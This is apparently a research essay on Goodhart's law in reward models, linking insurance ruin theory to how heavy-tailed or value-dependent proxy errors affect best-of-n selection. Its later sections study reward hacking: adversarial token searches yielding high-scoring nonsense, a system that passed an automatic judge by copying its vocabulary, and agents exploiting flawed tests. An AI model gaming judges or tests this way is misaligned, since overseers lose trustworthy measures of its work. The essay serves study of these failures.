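Suppose every storm brings two identical claims, and storms arrive half as often as claims did before, so the insurer pays the same amount on average. If storms are independent and claims are Pareto with tail index 3, the rule for a single ruinous claim applies to the cost of a storm, and ruin becomes about four times as likely when capital is large. With exponential claims, pairing halves the adjustment coefficient from 1/6 to 1/12. With capital of €60 million, the probability of ruin then rises from 0.00004 to 0.0056, a factor of about 150, and this factor keeps growing with capital. When capital is large, clustering therefore increases the probability of ruin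 by a larger factor if tails are light.

We can also let the shared Θ take a new, independent value after every k claims. For k = 1, claims are independent and Pareto. For larger k, the total of a block of k claims exceeds a large t with probability about

(k(k + 1)(k + 2)/6)·F̄(t),

compared with kF̄(t) for independent claims. Blocks are independent of one another, so the floor disappears, and an insurer with enough capital is (k + 1)(k + 2)/6 times as likely to be ruined as one with independent claims. If Θ changes after every twelve claims, or about once a year, this is roughly 30 times. Ruin then typically comes from one terrible year in which most of the claims are huge, so the big jump belongs to the year as a whole and not to any single claim.

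## What happens when the error depends on the true value?

The theorems on dependent claims give the probability that a total is extreme. But someone who optimises a proxy score U already has an extreme score and needs to know E[V | U ≥ t], the average true value V among answers that score at least t. Two reward models can have the same distribution of V, the same distribution of the error X and practically the same chance of an extreme score, but very different values of E[V | U ≥ t].

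Suppose V is uniform between 0 and 1, and X has the Pareto tail x⁻² for x ≥ 1. When X is in its top one per cent, V lies between 0.85 and 0.95 in one reward model and between 0.05 and 0.15 in another. We can arrange the other 99 per cent of answers so that V is still uniform overall. Answers with very high scores then have an average true value of about 0.9 under the first model and 0.1 under the second, compared with 0.5 for answers picked at random. In both models U exceeds a large t with probability about t⁻², so an insurer would have no reason to distinguish them.

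### From high scores to large errors

If V lies between 0 and 1, every answer with X ≥ t scores at least t, and every answer that scores at least t has X ≥ t − 1. A large power-law error that exceeds t − 1 nearly always exceeds t too, so the answers with U ≥ t and those with X ≥ t are almost the same, and for large t

E[V | U ≥ t] ≈ E[V | X ≥ t],

however V and X depend on each other. The argument works for any long-tailed error if V is bounded. It also works for a power-law error if V is unbounded but both of its tails fall exponentially.

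The separate tails of V and X don't determine E[V | X ≥ t], as the two reward models show. Tail dependence doesn't determine it either, because it describes only the very top of V's range, and the average depends on the whole range. Tail dependence is zero in both models, since V never exceeds 0.95 when X is in its top one per cent.

Ko and Tang's condition for dependent claims has a similar gap. It limits how much a large error can raise the chance of a high V, but it allows large errors to come with low values of V. One of their examples, which is harmless for an insurer, is a pair of claims whose product is always 1. Such negative dependence is about the worst possible for a proxy score. If V is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error X is 1/V, an answer that scores 1,000 has a true value of about 0.001.

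For any kind of dependence, selecting answers with U ≥ t multiplies the frequency of each true value v by a weight proportional to

P(X ≥ t − v | V = v).

When V and X are independent, v matters only through the required error, t − v. Better answers have an advantage because this error is smaller for them. When X depends on V, the distribution of the error also changes with v, and this change can easily outweigh the advantage.

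### Jointly normal value and error

Let V and X be jointly normal with mean zero, variances a and b, and covariance c. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove that for large t

E[V | U ≥ t] ≈ t·(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

When c = 0, this is the earlier rule for independent normals. The main text assumes that V has the larger variance. Under that assumption, a + c is positive because the size of c is always below √(ab), so the average true value grows without limit.

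If the error has the larger variance, a + c can be negative. With a = 1, b = 9 and c = −2, the average true value is about −t/6, so it falls without limit as the score rises. Answers that score exactly 6 have an average true value of −1 and an average error of 7.

But a + c is also the covariance between U and V. In this example their correlation is −0.41 before any optimisation, so a developer who checked a hundred ordinary answers would probably notice that the higher-scoring ones were worse. When U and V are jointly normal, the average V follows the same straight line at every score, so a proxy that is positively correlated with the true value on ordinary answers can't turn harmful at the extremes. The joint normal is thus a poor model of Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which the relation between score and true value changes at extreme scores.

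Majka and El-Mhamdi also report that a negative covariance raises the average true value and a positive one lowers it. This holds when V has the larger variance and the threshold t is fixed. With a = 4 and b = 1, the average V is about t for c = −1 and 0.71t for c = 1. But best-of-n selects a roughly fixed share of answers, and high scores are more common when c is positive. Among the top one in 1,000 answers, the average V is therefore higher for c = 1 (6.4) than for c = −1 (5.8).

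The correlation between U and V among answers above the threshold shrinks to zero as t grows, for any covariance. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign" Goodhart when V keeps rising towards its maximum.

### A heavy-tailed error that is largest for bad answers

Their other example has a very different outcome. V is exponential with mean 1, and the error is at least η. Given V = v, it exceeds x with probability

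P(X > x | V = v) = exp(−v(y − 1)), where y = (x/η)^α.

A small v makes large errors common. To find the overall tail of X, we average this probability over v, which has density exp(−v):

F̄_X(x) = ∫ exp(−v)·exp(−v(y − 1)) dv = ∫ exp(−vy) dv = 1/y = (η/x)^α.

The error is therefore Pareto with tail index α. (Majka and El-Mhamdi describe it by the exponent of its density, b, so the tail index is b − 1 in their notation.) The last integrand also gives the distribution of V among answers whose error exceeds x. Its density is proportional to exp(−vy), so V is exponential with mean 1/y. Hence

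E[V | X ≥ t] = (η/t)^α = F̄_X(t).

The average true value falls to zero, the lowest value V can take, and E[V | U ≥ t] falls at the same rate. If V and X were independent with the same marginal distributions, the average would return to the prior mean of 1.

Majka and El-Mhamdi stress that V falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. With η = 1, the average V among answers with errors above 10 is 0.01 for tail index 2 and 0.0001 for tail index 4. But errors above 10 are also a hundred times rarer when the tail index is 4, so this need not contradict the independent case, where heavier tails do more damage. By the formula, the average V among answers with the largest one per cent of errors is 0.01 for every tail index. For an optimiser that selects a fixed share of answers, the tail index would therefore have almost no effect once selection is strong.

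We can also reverse the dependence by giving each answer the true value of the opposite rank, so that the worst answer becomes the best. This doesn't change the distribution of true values or the distribution of errors.

| How V depends on X | Average V among the largest 1 in 1,000 errors | As selection gets stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Large errors go with bad answers | 0.001 | falls to zero |
| Independent | 1 | stays at the prior mean |
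| Large errors go with good answers | 7.5 | grows without limit |

In all three cases the error makes up nearly all of an extreme score, and U exceeds a large t with probability about F̄_X(t).

Majka and El-Mhamdi's construction resembles the insurance model of Albrecher, Constantinescu and Loisel, in which all claims share a random rate Θ. A low Θ makes large claims common, so an insurer that receives a huge claim should conclude that Θ is probably low. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's construction, a low V makes large errors common, so someone who sees a huge score should likewise conclude that V is probably low.

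### Errors whose spread depends on the answer

Light tails don't protect against this either. Suppose half the answers are right (V = 1) and half are wrong (V = 0). The error is normal with mean zero, and its standard deviation is 1 for right answers and 2 for wrong ones, perhaps because wrong answers are more varied and harder to judge. The table compares this with an error whose standard deviation is 1 for all answers.

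| Score | Chance the answer is right, equal spread | Chance the answer is right, wider spread for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.015 |

Unlike in the jointly normal example, the overall correlation between score and value is positive, at 0.30. The damage also appears at scores that aren't very rare, since about one answer in 320 scores 5 or more.

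Gui and colleagues prove the general result for a bounded V and a normal error whose standard deviation σ(v) varies continuously with the true value. If σ is largest at a single value of v, then as the score rises, V tends to that value, whether it is good or bad. To see why, take the logarithm of the density of a score t given v. Apart from a constant, it is

−t²/(2σ(v)²) + t·v/σ(v)² − v²/(2σ(v)²) − ln σ(v).

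For large t, the t² term matters most, and it depends on v only through the spread of the error. The advantage of a better answer appears in the t term, which grows more slowly. Selection therefore favours answers with the widest errors, and the true value matters only among answers with equally wide errors.

They also repeated their best-of-n simulations with a normal error whose spread was about seven times as large for the worst answers as for the best. At four of the six levels of correlation, the average true value clearly rose and then fell as n grew. The largest fall was 1.94 on a scale 3.46 wide, which left the average below that of a random choice. Rank accuracy, a standard measure of how well the score orders answers, was still as high as 0.83 in one of the failing cases. When the spread was instead largest for the best answers, more draws helped at all six correlations.

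An error proportional to the true value also has this effect. If U = V(1 + ε) with ε normal, the error's spread is proportional to |V|. Suppose V runs from −2 for a disastrous answer to 1 for an excellent one. The disastrous answers then have the widest errors, so best-of-n converges to them as n grows.

When V takes only two values, as with right and wrong answers, Gui and colleagues don't need to assume anything about the error. The chance that a high-scoring answer is right depends only on the ratio of the score density among right answers to the score density among wrong ones. If this ratio tends to infinity as the score rises, nearly all top answers are right. If it tends to 1, the chance returns to its base value, and if it tends to zero, nearly all top answers are wrong. Developers can estimate the ratio directly for tasks with checkable answers.

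The error's tail index can also depend on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of V, yet the average V falls to minus infinity as the proxy score rises. In their example, −V is exponential with mean 1, so V is never positive. Given V = v, the upper tail of the error has index 3 + 1/(1 − v). The index is 4 for the best answers (v = 0) and approaches 3 as answers get worse.

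Very bad answers are rare in the base distribution, but their errors have heavier tails, which eventually outweigh that rarity. An answer with value v has density exp(v), and its error exceeds t with probability of roughly t^(−3 − 1/(1 − v)). The product of the two is largest near v = 1 − √(ln t), which falls without limit as t grows, but slowly. As t rises from a thousand to a trillion, √(ln t) only doubles, from 2.6 to 5.3. The example proves that unlimited harm is possible, but not that an optimiser would get far towards it. A developer who measured the mean and variance of the error at each level of quality would not detect the problem.

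### Unbiased, light-tailed and still useless

Extreme proxy scores need not reflect high true value, even if the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of V. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which V is standard normal. The error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so the reward model scores every very good answer without error.

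A score of 100 could come from a true value of 100 with no error, or from an ordinary answer with an error of about 100. The ordinary answer is overwhelmingly more likely because the error has twice the standard deviation of V, so V almost certainly lies between −1 and 1. If the error were instead normal with variance 4 and independent of V, the average true value at this score would be 20. Removing the error from the best answers makes the result much worse because they need some positive error to reach the highest scores.

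Direct calculation gives a limit of 1 for the average V, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state. Among answers with V between −1 and 1, those with a higher V need a smaller error to reach a given score. For a normal error with variance 4, selection at a score of t multiplies the frequency of v by about exp(tv/4 − v²/8). As t grows, this pushes V towards the top of the interval. The average is about 0.56 at a score of 10 and 0.96 at 100.

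The value 0 is the average of V given a large error U, since the size of the error doesn't depend on V within the interval. This may explain the slip. Replacing U with X is safe only when errors of t − 1 and t are about equally common, and for normal errors they aren't. Gui and colleagues' ordering gives the correct limit of 1, because the errors are widest for every V between −1 and 1, and 1 is the highest of these values. Their point still holds, since V stays bounded either way.

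### Is independence a reasonable assumption?

Critics of the independent model say that proxies usually fail because they behave differently in different domains. Smiles are normally good evidence that people are happy, but not in a world full of smiling mannequins. An expert can usually tell whether a research proposal is good, but perhaps not if its writer is skilled at manipulating experts. In these cases, the error is large because of the kind of answer being scored, and answers of that kind may well be bad.

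Kwa and colleagues accept that independence "seems to be violated in practice". They assumed it to find out whether optimisation can fail even when the error is only noise. In early discussions, they expected similar theorems to hold under much weaker assumptions, such as a light-tailed error at each level of V. Their own counterexample rules out the simplest version, and they now write that the obvious ways of weakening independence make the result false.

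Whether the error is independent of the true value also depends on the scale of the score. If U = V/2 plus independent noise, then the error X = U − V falls as V rises, even though the score is sensible. Doubling the score restores independence. But if the score has a maximum, no such rescaling can make the error independent, because the best answers can't have large positive errors.

I think the critics are right about the encouraging theorem, in which V grows without limit when the error is light-tailed. It can fail just because the error's spread differs between kinds of answer, as it very probably does in real reward models. The discouraging theorem is more robust. Once a heavy-tailed error dominates, selecting for a high score no longer selects for true value itself, whether or not the error and true value are independent. V is then high only if huge errors happen to be more common on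 good answers.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that optimising small reward models hard enough lowers the true value. Light-tailed errors shouldn't do this if they are independent of V, but the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors may depend on V because answers with large errors may have features that people dislike. They add that developers might try to build reward models whose errors are unrelated to human preferences. They also mention other explanations, including heavy tails that their search missed.

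In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) give more weight to the tails. They read the work of El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka as suggesting that their relative thickness is "the primary determinant" of the outcome. They argue that the error probably has the thicker tail for general-purpose AI, so harmful over-optimisation is a plausible default. Since nobody can locate the turning point in advance, they want a limit on how hard developers optimise.

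The dependent cases count against the claim about tails. For power laws, relative thickness determines which term makes the score extreme. If V has a power-law tail and both tails of the error have a larger index, V makes up nearly all of an extreme score, however the two depend on each other. But if the error has the heavier tail, tail thickness doesn't determine the average true value. In the table above, that average falls to zero, stays at the prior mean or grows without limit, with the same tails each time. Maier and colleagues may still be right that harm is the default, but they would need evidence that answers with huge errors are usually bad.

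### Which insurance tools help?

Conditioning on a common factor, as Foss and Richards do for claims, carries over well. For a proxy score, the true value itself can be the factor. Choose a long-tailed reference tail F̄, and suppose that for each v the ratio

P(X > t | V = v)/F̄(t)

tends to a weight w(v) as t grows. If V is bounded, the ratios are bounded and the average weight is positive, Bayes' rule gives

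E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V·w(V)] / E[w(V)].

If large errors are equally common at every level of V, the weights are equal and the average returns to the prior mean, as it does under independence. If half the answers are right and large errors are three times as common among wrong answers as among right ones, a quarter of the top-scoring answers are right.

Foss and colleagues' formula for modulated random walks uses the same kind of weights, but only through their average, E[w(V)]. An optimiser also needs information about which answers have the large weights, which the insurer's formula loses by averaging.

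The factor can also be the domain, which lets us put numbers on the critics' objection. Suppose 99 per cent of a language model's answers are ordinary, with an average true value of 0.6. The other 1 per cent are persuasive nonsense, with an average true value of 0.1, and very large errors are a thousand times as common among them as among ordinary answers. Suppose also that V and X are independent within each domain. About 91 per cent of extreme scores then come from the nonsense, and the average true value of answers with extreme scores is 0.145, compared with 0.595 for all answers. The theorem for independent heavy-tailed errors still holds within each domain, but selecting for extreme scores changes the mix of domains.

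This calculation describes selection from a fixed base distribution. A language model in training can also learn to produce more answers from the domain with the largest errors, which may greatly increase that domain's share of the answers.

Worst-case bounds are less useful. An insurer that knows the distribution of each claim but not their dependence can bound the probability of an extreme total. Two claims can't add up to more than t unless one exceeds t/2, so the probability is at most 2F̄(t/2), or 16F̄(t) for Pareto claims with tail index 3. This bound is of little use when an optimiser is searching for high scores, because it will produce one however rare they are. The equivalent bound for the average true value is almost uninformative, because if only the separate distributions are known, the largest errors could all belong to the worst answers, and E[V | X ≥ t] could be as low as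 V ever gets.

A worst-case calculation becomes useful if we can limit how strongly the error depends on V. Suppose that, at every level of V, errors above t are at most M times as common as they are overall. Each true value is then at most M times as common among answers with large errors as among all answers. The lowest possible E[V | X ≥ t] is therefore the average V of the worst 1/M of all answers. Insurers calculate the same kind of average for their worst losses and call it expected shortfall or tail value at risk. If V is uniform between 0 and 1 and M is 4, the average can't fall below 0.125. In the example where large errors are three times as common among wrong answers, M is 1.5 and the bound is one quarter, which equals the actual average.

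M is hard to find. If the errors that matter occur once in 1,000 answers, a sample of 10,000 checked answers contains only about ten of them, too few to tell how they are spread across good and bad answers.

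## What do measurements of real reward models show?

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues plotted tens of thousands of scores from two public reward models to find out whether real errors have heavy tails. Most of the scores looked light-tailed. Two years later, Gui and colleagues found that one of the same reward models tends to score incorrect programs higher than correct ones. Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs gives a worse result than choosing one at random.

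### How to measure a tail

A log-survival plot shows the logarithm of the share of scores above each level t. An exponential tail gives a straight line, a normal tail bends down increasingly steeply, and a power-law tail flattens out. The slope at the far right approaches the limit λ that separates Gui and colleagues' three cases for independent errors.

The Hill estimator turns the tail into a number. Take the K largest scores, divide each by the next score below them, and average the logarithms of the ratios:

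H = (1/K) · Σ ln(x₍ᵢ₎ / x₍K+1₎), for i from 1 to K.

If the tail is a power law with index α, these logarithms behave like draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, so H estimates 1/α. The typical error of H is H/√K, or 10 per cent of H for K = 100. A larger K reduces this error but includes more ordinary scores, which may not follow the power law.

The estimator also returns a number when the distribution has no tail index. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, it estimates an index of about 3.1 from the top tenth of values, 5.5 from the top hundredth and 7.8 from the top thousandth. Statisticians therefore plot H for many values of K and look for a range of K where H stays level.

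H depends on where zero is, but reward model scores have no fixed zero. Suppose scores above 10 follow a power law with index 2. Adding 10 to every score changes the estimated index to 3.3, even though no comparison between two answers changes.

### What a sample of scores leaves out

A developer usually knows the score U but not the error X. If V and X are independent, this matters little. Choose c so that V exceeds −c at least half the time. Then

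F̄_U(t) ≥ ½ · F̄_X(t + c),

and a heavy-tailed error would give a heavy-tailed score. Without independence, errors can hide. Suppose a few answers are disastrous, with V = −1,000, and the reward model gives them a score of 2, like most other answers. Their error is 1,002, but the scores look perfectly ordinary. Kwa and colleagues accept that heavy tails in V and X could cancel out in U, but they don't expect it in practice. It seems less far-fetched for a reward model that overlooks rare disasters.

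For tasks with checkable answers, Gui and colleagues suggest plotting only the scores of wrong answers. Every wrong answer has true value V = 0, so its score equals its error.

Real scores also have a maximum, so a power law can hold only over a limited range. Developers need to know whether that range includes the scores that optimisation will reach.

The sample may also be too small. If one answer in 100,000 has an enormous error, a sample of 30,000 has a 74 per cent chance of containing no such answer. Best-of-64 would hardly ever draw one either, but training could make such answers common.

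### Mostly light tails

Kwa and colleagues tested a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model from the OpenAssistant project and a larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens for Starling to score.

The small model's scores for random tokens looked roughly normal, and so did Starling's scores for Llama's texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify. Their tail was heavier than a normal one, with one outlier, and H was near 0.20 over part of its range. If H held steady at that value, the tail index would be 5, but a light-tailed exponential quantity gives a similar H, 0.18, in its top hundredth. Kwa and colleagues put more weight on the result for Llama's texts, because a chat model is a more realistic starting point for training than random tokens. Zhang and colleagues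 report that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they had to make their training rewards heavy-tailed artificially.

Random samples rarely reach extreme scores, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring inputs with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method that changes tokens based on the reward model's gradients. The best input scored 2.24. Its probability under Llama was about exp(−1340), similar to that of a string of random tokens.

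A policy that produced this input 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise behaved like Llama, would have a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats. Its average score would rise by only about 0.026, though the paper's printed figures give 0.019, perhaps because of a missing minus sign. Keeping only the top one in 630,000 of Llama's answers gives the same KL divergence, but raises the average by nearly five standard deviations if scores are normally distributed.

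Training with a KL penalty of weight β would favour such an input only if its score were high enough to make up for its tiny probability. The penalised optimum multiplies probabilities by exp(U/β), so with β = 0.1 the input would have to score about 134 points more than ordinary answers. It scored two or three points more. This calculation covers only one exact string, but even if each of its 133 tokens had ten equally good alternatives, all the variants together would be exp(306) times as probable, which is still far too little for training to favour them.

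A different attack, called TOMPA, reached much higher scores. In the token-search test mentioned earlier, Zhang and colleagues used it to train a language model with 1.7 billion parameters against a reward model with 8 billion. TOMPA passes the policy's raw token numbers to the reward model without the question, and the policy can end up producing nonsense that scores abnormally well. Under a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution's. Because these scores came from a policy in training rather than a base distribution, they don't show that high-scoring nonsense is common enough among ordinary answers to give their scores a heavy tail.

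### Why did quality fall in earlier experiments?

In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton optimised the scores of small reward models and measured the true value with a larger reward model, which stood in for human judgement. As optimisation went on, the small model's score kept rising, while the larger model's score rose at first and then fell.

Kwa and colleagues favor the explanation that the errors depend on value. They also say that the OpenAI reward models used in these experiments may have had heavier tails than the open models they tested.

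The size of the drop in quality can help to distinguish these explanations. If errors are independent of true value, the average true value of high-scoring answers can fall back to the prior mean but no lower. A clear drop below that mean therefore means that the errors depend on true value.

### Six failures, all in code

Gui and colleagues looked for such drops in a public data set called PPE. It has 32 answers to each question, written by four language models, and records which answers are correct. The questions cover mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, instruction-following and short Python programs. They tested 13 reward models on each of these five tasks, which gives 65 pairings.

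In 59 of the 65 pairings, the top eighth of answers by score (four of the 32 to each question) was right at least as often as the average answer. In the other six, all on the programming task MBPP+, it was right less often.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Right program scored above wrong one (%) | Top eighth compared with average (points) | Best n | Accuracy lost by n = 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
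| Eurus-7B | 54 | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51 | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Starling-7B | 39 | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46 | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45 | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48 | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |

The evidence is strongest for Eurus, Starling, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron. Limiting n improved results on held-out questions for all four, and the gains remained significant after a correction for testing many pairings. Nemotron has 340 billion parameters, so even a very large reward model can benefit from limiting n.

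The heavy-tail theory predicts that a reward model with independent errors ranks ordinary answers fairly well and loses its advantage only at the top. But four of these six reward models did worse than chance at telling right programs from wrong ones overall, so best-of-n was harmful from n = 2 onward. The eighth of programs they scored highest was also worse than average, which independent errors can't cause, however heavy their tails. The failures are therefore better evidence of dependence between error and value than of heavy tails.

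Eurus comes closest to the predicted pattern, because it gains accuracy at n = 2 before losing it. But its average combines very different results for different language models. The eighth of programs that Eurus scored highest was 13.0 points better than average when Llama-3-8B wrote the programs, and 12.7 points worse when Claude 3 Haiku did. The other five reward models also improved results for some language models and worsened them for others. A developer who tests a reward model on one language model's answers can't assume that the result holds for another's.

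Starling 7B-alpha is the reward model whose scores for Llama's texts had looked normal. Its scores on programs could have a heavier tail, but the failure doesn't require one, because a reward model with light-tailed scores can still rank the wrong programs first.

A pool of 32 answers can't show problems that appear only at larger n. Within the pool, the result also depends somewhat on the cutoff for top-scoring answers. In the top sixteenth, one pairing in the science task also falls below average, while in the top quarter Eurus is just above average.

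### A failure that came from the format

Gui and colleagues also ran a more controlled test. The language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 and 1,319 school problems from the benchmark GSM8K. Four reward models scored the answers, both with and without the question. Accuracy clearly fell as n grew in only one of the 16 combinations of reward model, benchmark and presence of the question, which was the reward model Tulu-3 8B on MATH-500 without the question.

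The missing question is the obvious explanation, since nobody can judge an answer without knowing what was asked, but the change in format could also have affected the scores. Without the question, the answer appeared as if a user had written it, instead of as an assistant's reply. Gui and colleagues therefore scored the same answers again in the normal format, once with "[Question omitted]" in place of the question and once with a question from another problem.

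| Input to Tulu-3 8B | Right answer scored above wrong one (%) | Top 1% compared with average (points) | Best n | Accuracy lost by n = 256 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74 | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5 |
| Answer alone | 58 | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 |
| "[Question omitted]" and answer | 70 | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8 |
| Another question and answer | 61 | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0 |

Only the 6.0-point loss is clearly different from zero, so a missing question is not enough to cause the failure. The changed format probably contributed.

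With the answer alone, accuracy rose until n reached 3 or 4, then fell. A heavy-tailed error would also produce a rise and fall, but the early peak counts against that explanation. It means that answers stop improving at around the 75th percentile of scores, well inside the range of ordinary answers. The highest-scoring answers in this condition were also shorter than the rest and less likely to contain a marked final answer, so the reward model wasn't simply favouring length.

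### Can the scores alone give a warning?

Gui and colleagues used the PPE data to test three warning signals. They split the questions in each of the 65 pairings in half. They used one half to compute the signals and set a limit on n, and the other to test whether the limit helped. They then swapped the halves, which gave 130 cases. The limit clearly helped in nine of them, eight in programming and one in science.

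Each signal was measured by its AUC, the chance that it is stronger in a randomly chosen case where the limit helped than in one where the limit didn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Signal | Needs to know which answers are right | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few right answers in the top eighth | yes | 0.983 | 0.954 to 0.998 |
| Poor ranking of answers overall | yes | 0.972 | 0.927 to 0.995 |
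| Wide spread of the top scores | no | 0.355 | 0.133 to 0.589 |

The spread of the scores did no better than guessing. The difference between the other two signals is too small to be reliable. The reward models with bad top scores here also ranked answers badly overall, so ordinary ranking accuracy also identified them. The two signals would differ for a reward model that ranks well overall but fails at the top, as they did in one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, but none of these reward models fit that description. The exact AUC values aren't very reliable because there were only nine positive cases, nearly all from one task.

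The limits set in response to the warning raised accuracy by 9.2 points in the six bad pairings and by 0.85 points on average over all 65, compared with always taking the best of 32 answers. Favouring high-ranked answers among the 32 without always taking the top one gained almost as much.

### Why counting answers beats measuring errors

When answers are either right or wrong, the strength of a high score as evidence that an answer is right depends only on the ratio discussed earlier, which is how common that score is among right answers divided by how common it is among wrong ones. This is why the spread of scores predicted so little.

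Suppose 60 per cent of all answers are right, but only half of those in the top eighth by score. The odds that an answer is right then fall by a third, from 1.5 overall to 1 in the top eighth. If the errors of the wrong answers in the top eighth were a hundred times as large, the top eighth would contain the same answers. The larger errors would do no extra harm, since a wrong answer is worth 0 whatever its score. The size of an error matters only if it lifts a wrong answer above right ones.

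We can't determine this ratio from the distribution of U alone, because swapping the labels "right" and "wrong" on the top-scoring answers wouldn't change any plot of the scores.

The tails of the two groups still matter, but only in comparison with each other. Gui and colleagues show that, for many families of distributions, the group with the heavier tail supplies nearly all the most extreme scores. If the tails have the same shape, the group with the wider spread does. The higher value of right answers determines which group supplies them only if the spreads are also equal.

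For example, suppose right and wrong answers are equally common, and the scores of each have a standard deviation of 1. The scores of right answers are normal with mean 2, and those of wrong answers follow a Laplace distribution with mean 0. The chance that an answer is right is 96 per cent at a score of 4, 48 per cent at 6, and less than 0.1 per cent at 8. A test for heavy tails would not detect this problem, because both distributions are light-tailed.

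Estimating the ratio doesn't have to take many labels, because a developer can easily generate and score many answers and check only the top ones. Scoring 100,000 answers and checking the 100 with the highest scores gives the share of correct answers in the top thousandth, with a standard error of about five percentage points. Labeling answers at random would take about 100,000 labels to include as many top answers. In many real tasks, even 100 answers are hard to check, so methods that need no labels are attractive.

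### A method that uses only the scores

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) proposes one such method. For each prompt, it estimates the shape of the upper end of the scores and uses that shape to decide how strongly to favour the highest scores.

The method rescales scores to lie between 0 and 1, then applies the Hill estimator to 1/(1 − U), where U is the rescaled score. If the four highest scores are 0.99, 0.98, 0.96 and 0.92, their distances from the maximum of 1 are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08. With K = 3, the Hill estimate H is the average of ln 8, ln 4 and ln 2, which is about 1.4. A large H means many answers score close to the maximum. Hsu and colleagues call this a heavy tail, although a bounded score is always light-tailed in the sense used here.

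They then set an order between 1 and 2,

order = 1 + H/(H + H₀),

where H₀ is the median of H over all prompts. At order 1, the method picks an answer with probability proportional to an exponential of its score, like the Esscher transform. At order 2, the probability grows only in a straight line with the score, so the top answers have less of an advantage. The two ends correspond to penalties based on KL and on chi-squared divergence.

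Hsu and colleagues justify this choice with an upper bound on the true reward lost through imperfect selection. Exponential weights make answers near the maximum easier to find when there are few of them, but when there are many, the weights help little and make the policy more exposed to errors. The bound depends on the reward model's average squared error, but not on whether the large errors fall on good or bad answers.

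The experiments covered school mathematics, competition mathematics, and college mathematics and chemistry, with three language models and four reward models, and included a test of general instruction-following. As n increased from 1 to 1,024, best-of-n first raised accuracy and then lowered it in many combinations, while the most cautious method's accuracy levelled off early. Best-of-Tails generally reached a higher accuracy than the cautious method without the late fall. It beat every alternative in some combinations but only matched the better of the two extremes in others.

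These results count in the method's favour. Gui and colleagues' AUC of 0.355 doesn't refute them, because it is for a simple measure of spread and the PPE scores lack the normalisation needed for a direct comparison. Hsu and colleagues, who used different reward models and a larger n, also found falls in accuracy on mathematics, where Gui and colleagues found almost none. The rarity of failures in PPE may therefore not carry over to other settings.

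Still, the method would make the same choices if all the top-scoring answers were wrong. It can limit the damage by relying less on the score, but it can't detect it. The main experiments compare the method only with the two extremes, not with a fixed order in between, so some of the gain may come from taking a middle course rather than from measuring each prompt's tail.

The estimates are also noisy. Hsu and colleagues set K to about √n, so the typical error of H is about 18 per cent for n = 1,024 and over 40 per cent for n = 32. They acknowledge that variance is high below n = 50 and that the estimator can give misleading results when scores have several separate peaks.

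### One rare exploit or many small biases?

The failures in programming look more like many small biases. Gui and colleagues compared wrong programs that scored in the top eighth with other wrong programs. The high-scoring ones were about 13 per cent longer and slightly more likely to be valid Python, to define the required function and to include a description of it. They were also 13 percentage points more likely to come with an explanation outside the code. These correlations don't prove that polish caused the high scores, but they don't suggest that any single trick produced an enormous score.

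*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a failure in a deployed system where an automatic judge checked whether explanations of reported defects were acceptable. A single prompt revision led the system to use the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the pass rate rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The share of reported defects that were real did not change. Each answer could only pass or fail, so no single answer had an unusually large error. The gain came from the same small change in wording across a large share of the answers.

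Rewards from automatic tests work in a similar way. If a program earns 1 for passing its tests and 0 for failing, the error X is 1 for a wrong program that passes, −1 for a right program that fails, and 0 otherwise. The tail index of X is then irrelevant, and the share of passes that are false matters instead. Suppose a model exploits a flaw in the tests in 1 per cent of its attempts. About 1 in 21 passes is then false on a task that it solves correctly 20 per cent of the time, compared with 10 in 11 on a task that it solves correctly 0.1 per cent of the time.

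Selection is still useful on the harder task, because an answer that passes has a 9 per cent chance of being right, compared with 0.1 per cent for an average attempt. Training is more dangerous, because in the simplified model described earlier, the more common of two answers with equal scores gains probability faster. If the exploit and the honest solution are each a single answer, the exploit's probability at first grows ten times as fast as the honest solution's.

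Longer tasks may make exploits still more common relative to honest successes. Suppose an agent must get every step right to succeed honestly. At each step, it has a 99 per cent chance of doing so and a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a way to fool the final test. With 50 steps, it succeeds honestly 61 per cent of the time and finds an exploit 5 per cent of the time. With 200 steps, the figures are 13 and 18 per cent. A single exploit is enough to earn the full reward, so a high score doesn't require many small biases to add up, as it does when a reward model scores every step. Real agents can correct mistakes, and real flaws in tests are not spread evenly over the steps, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.
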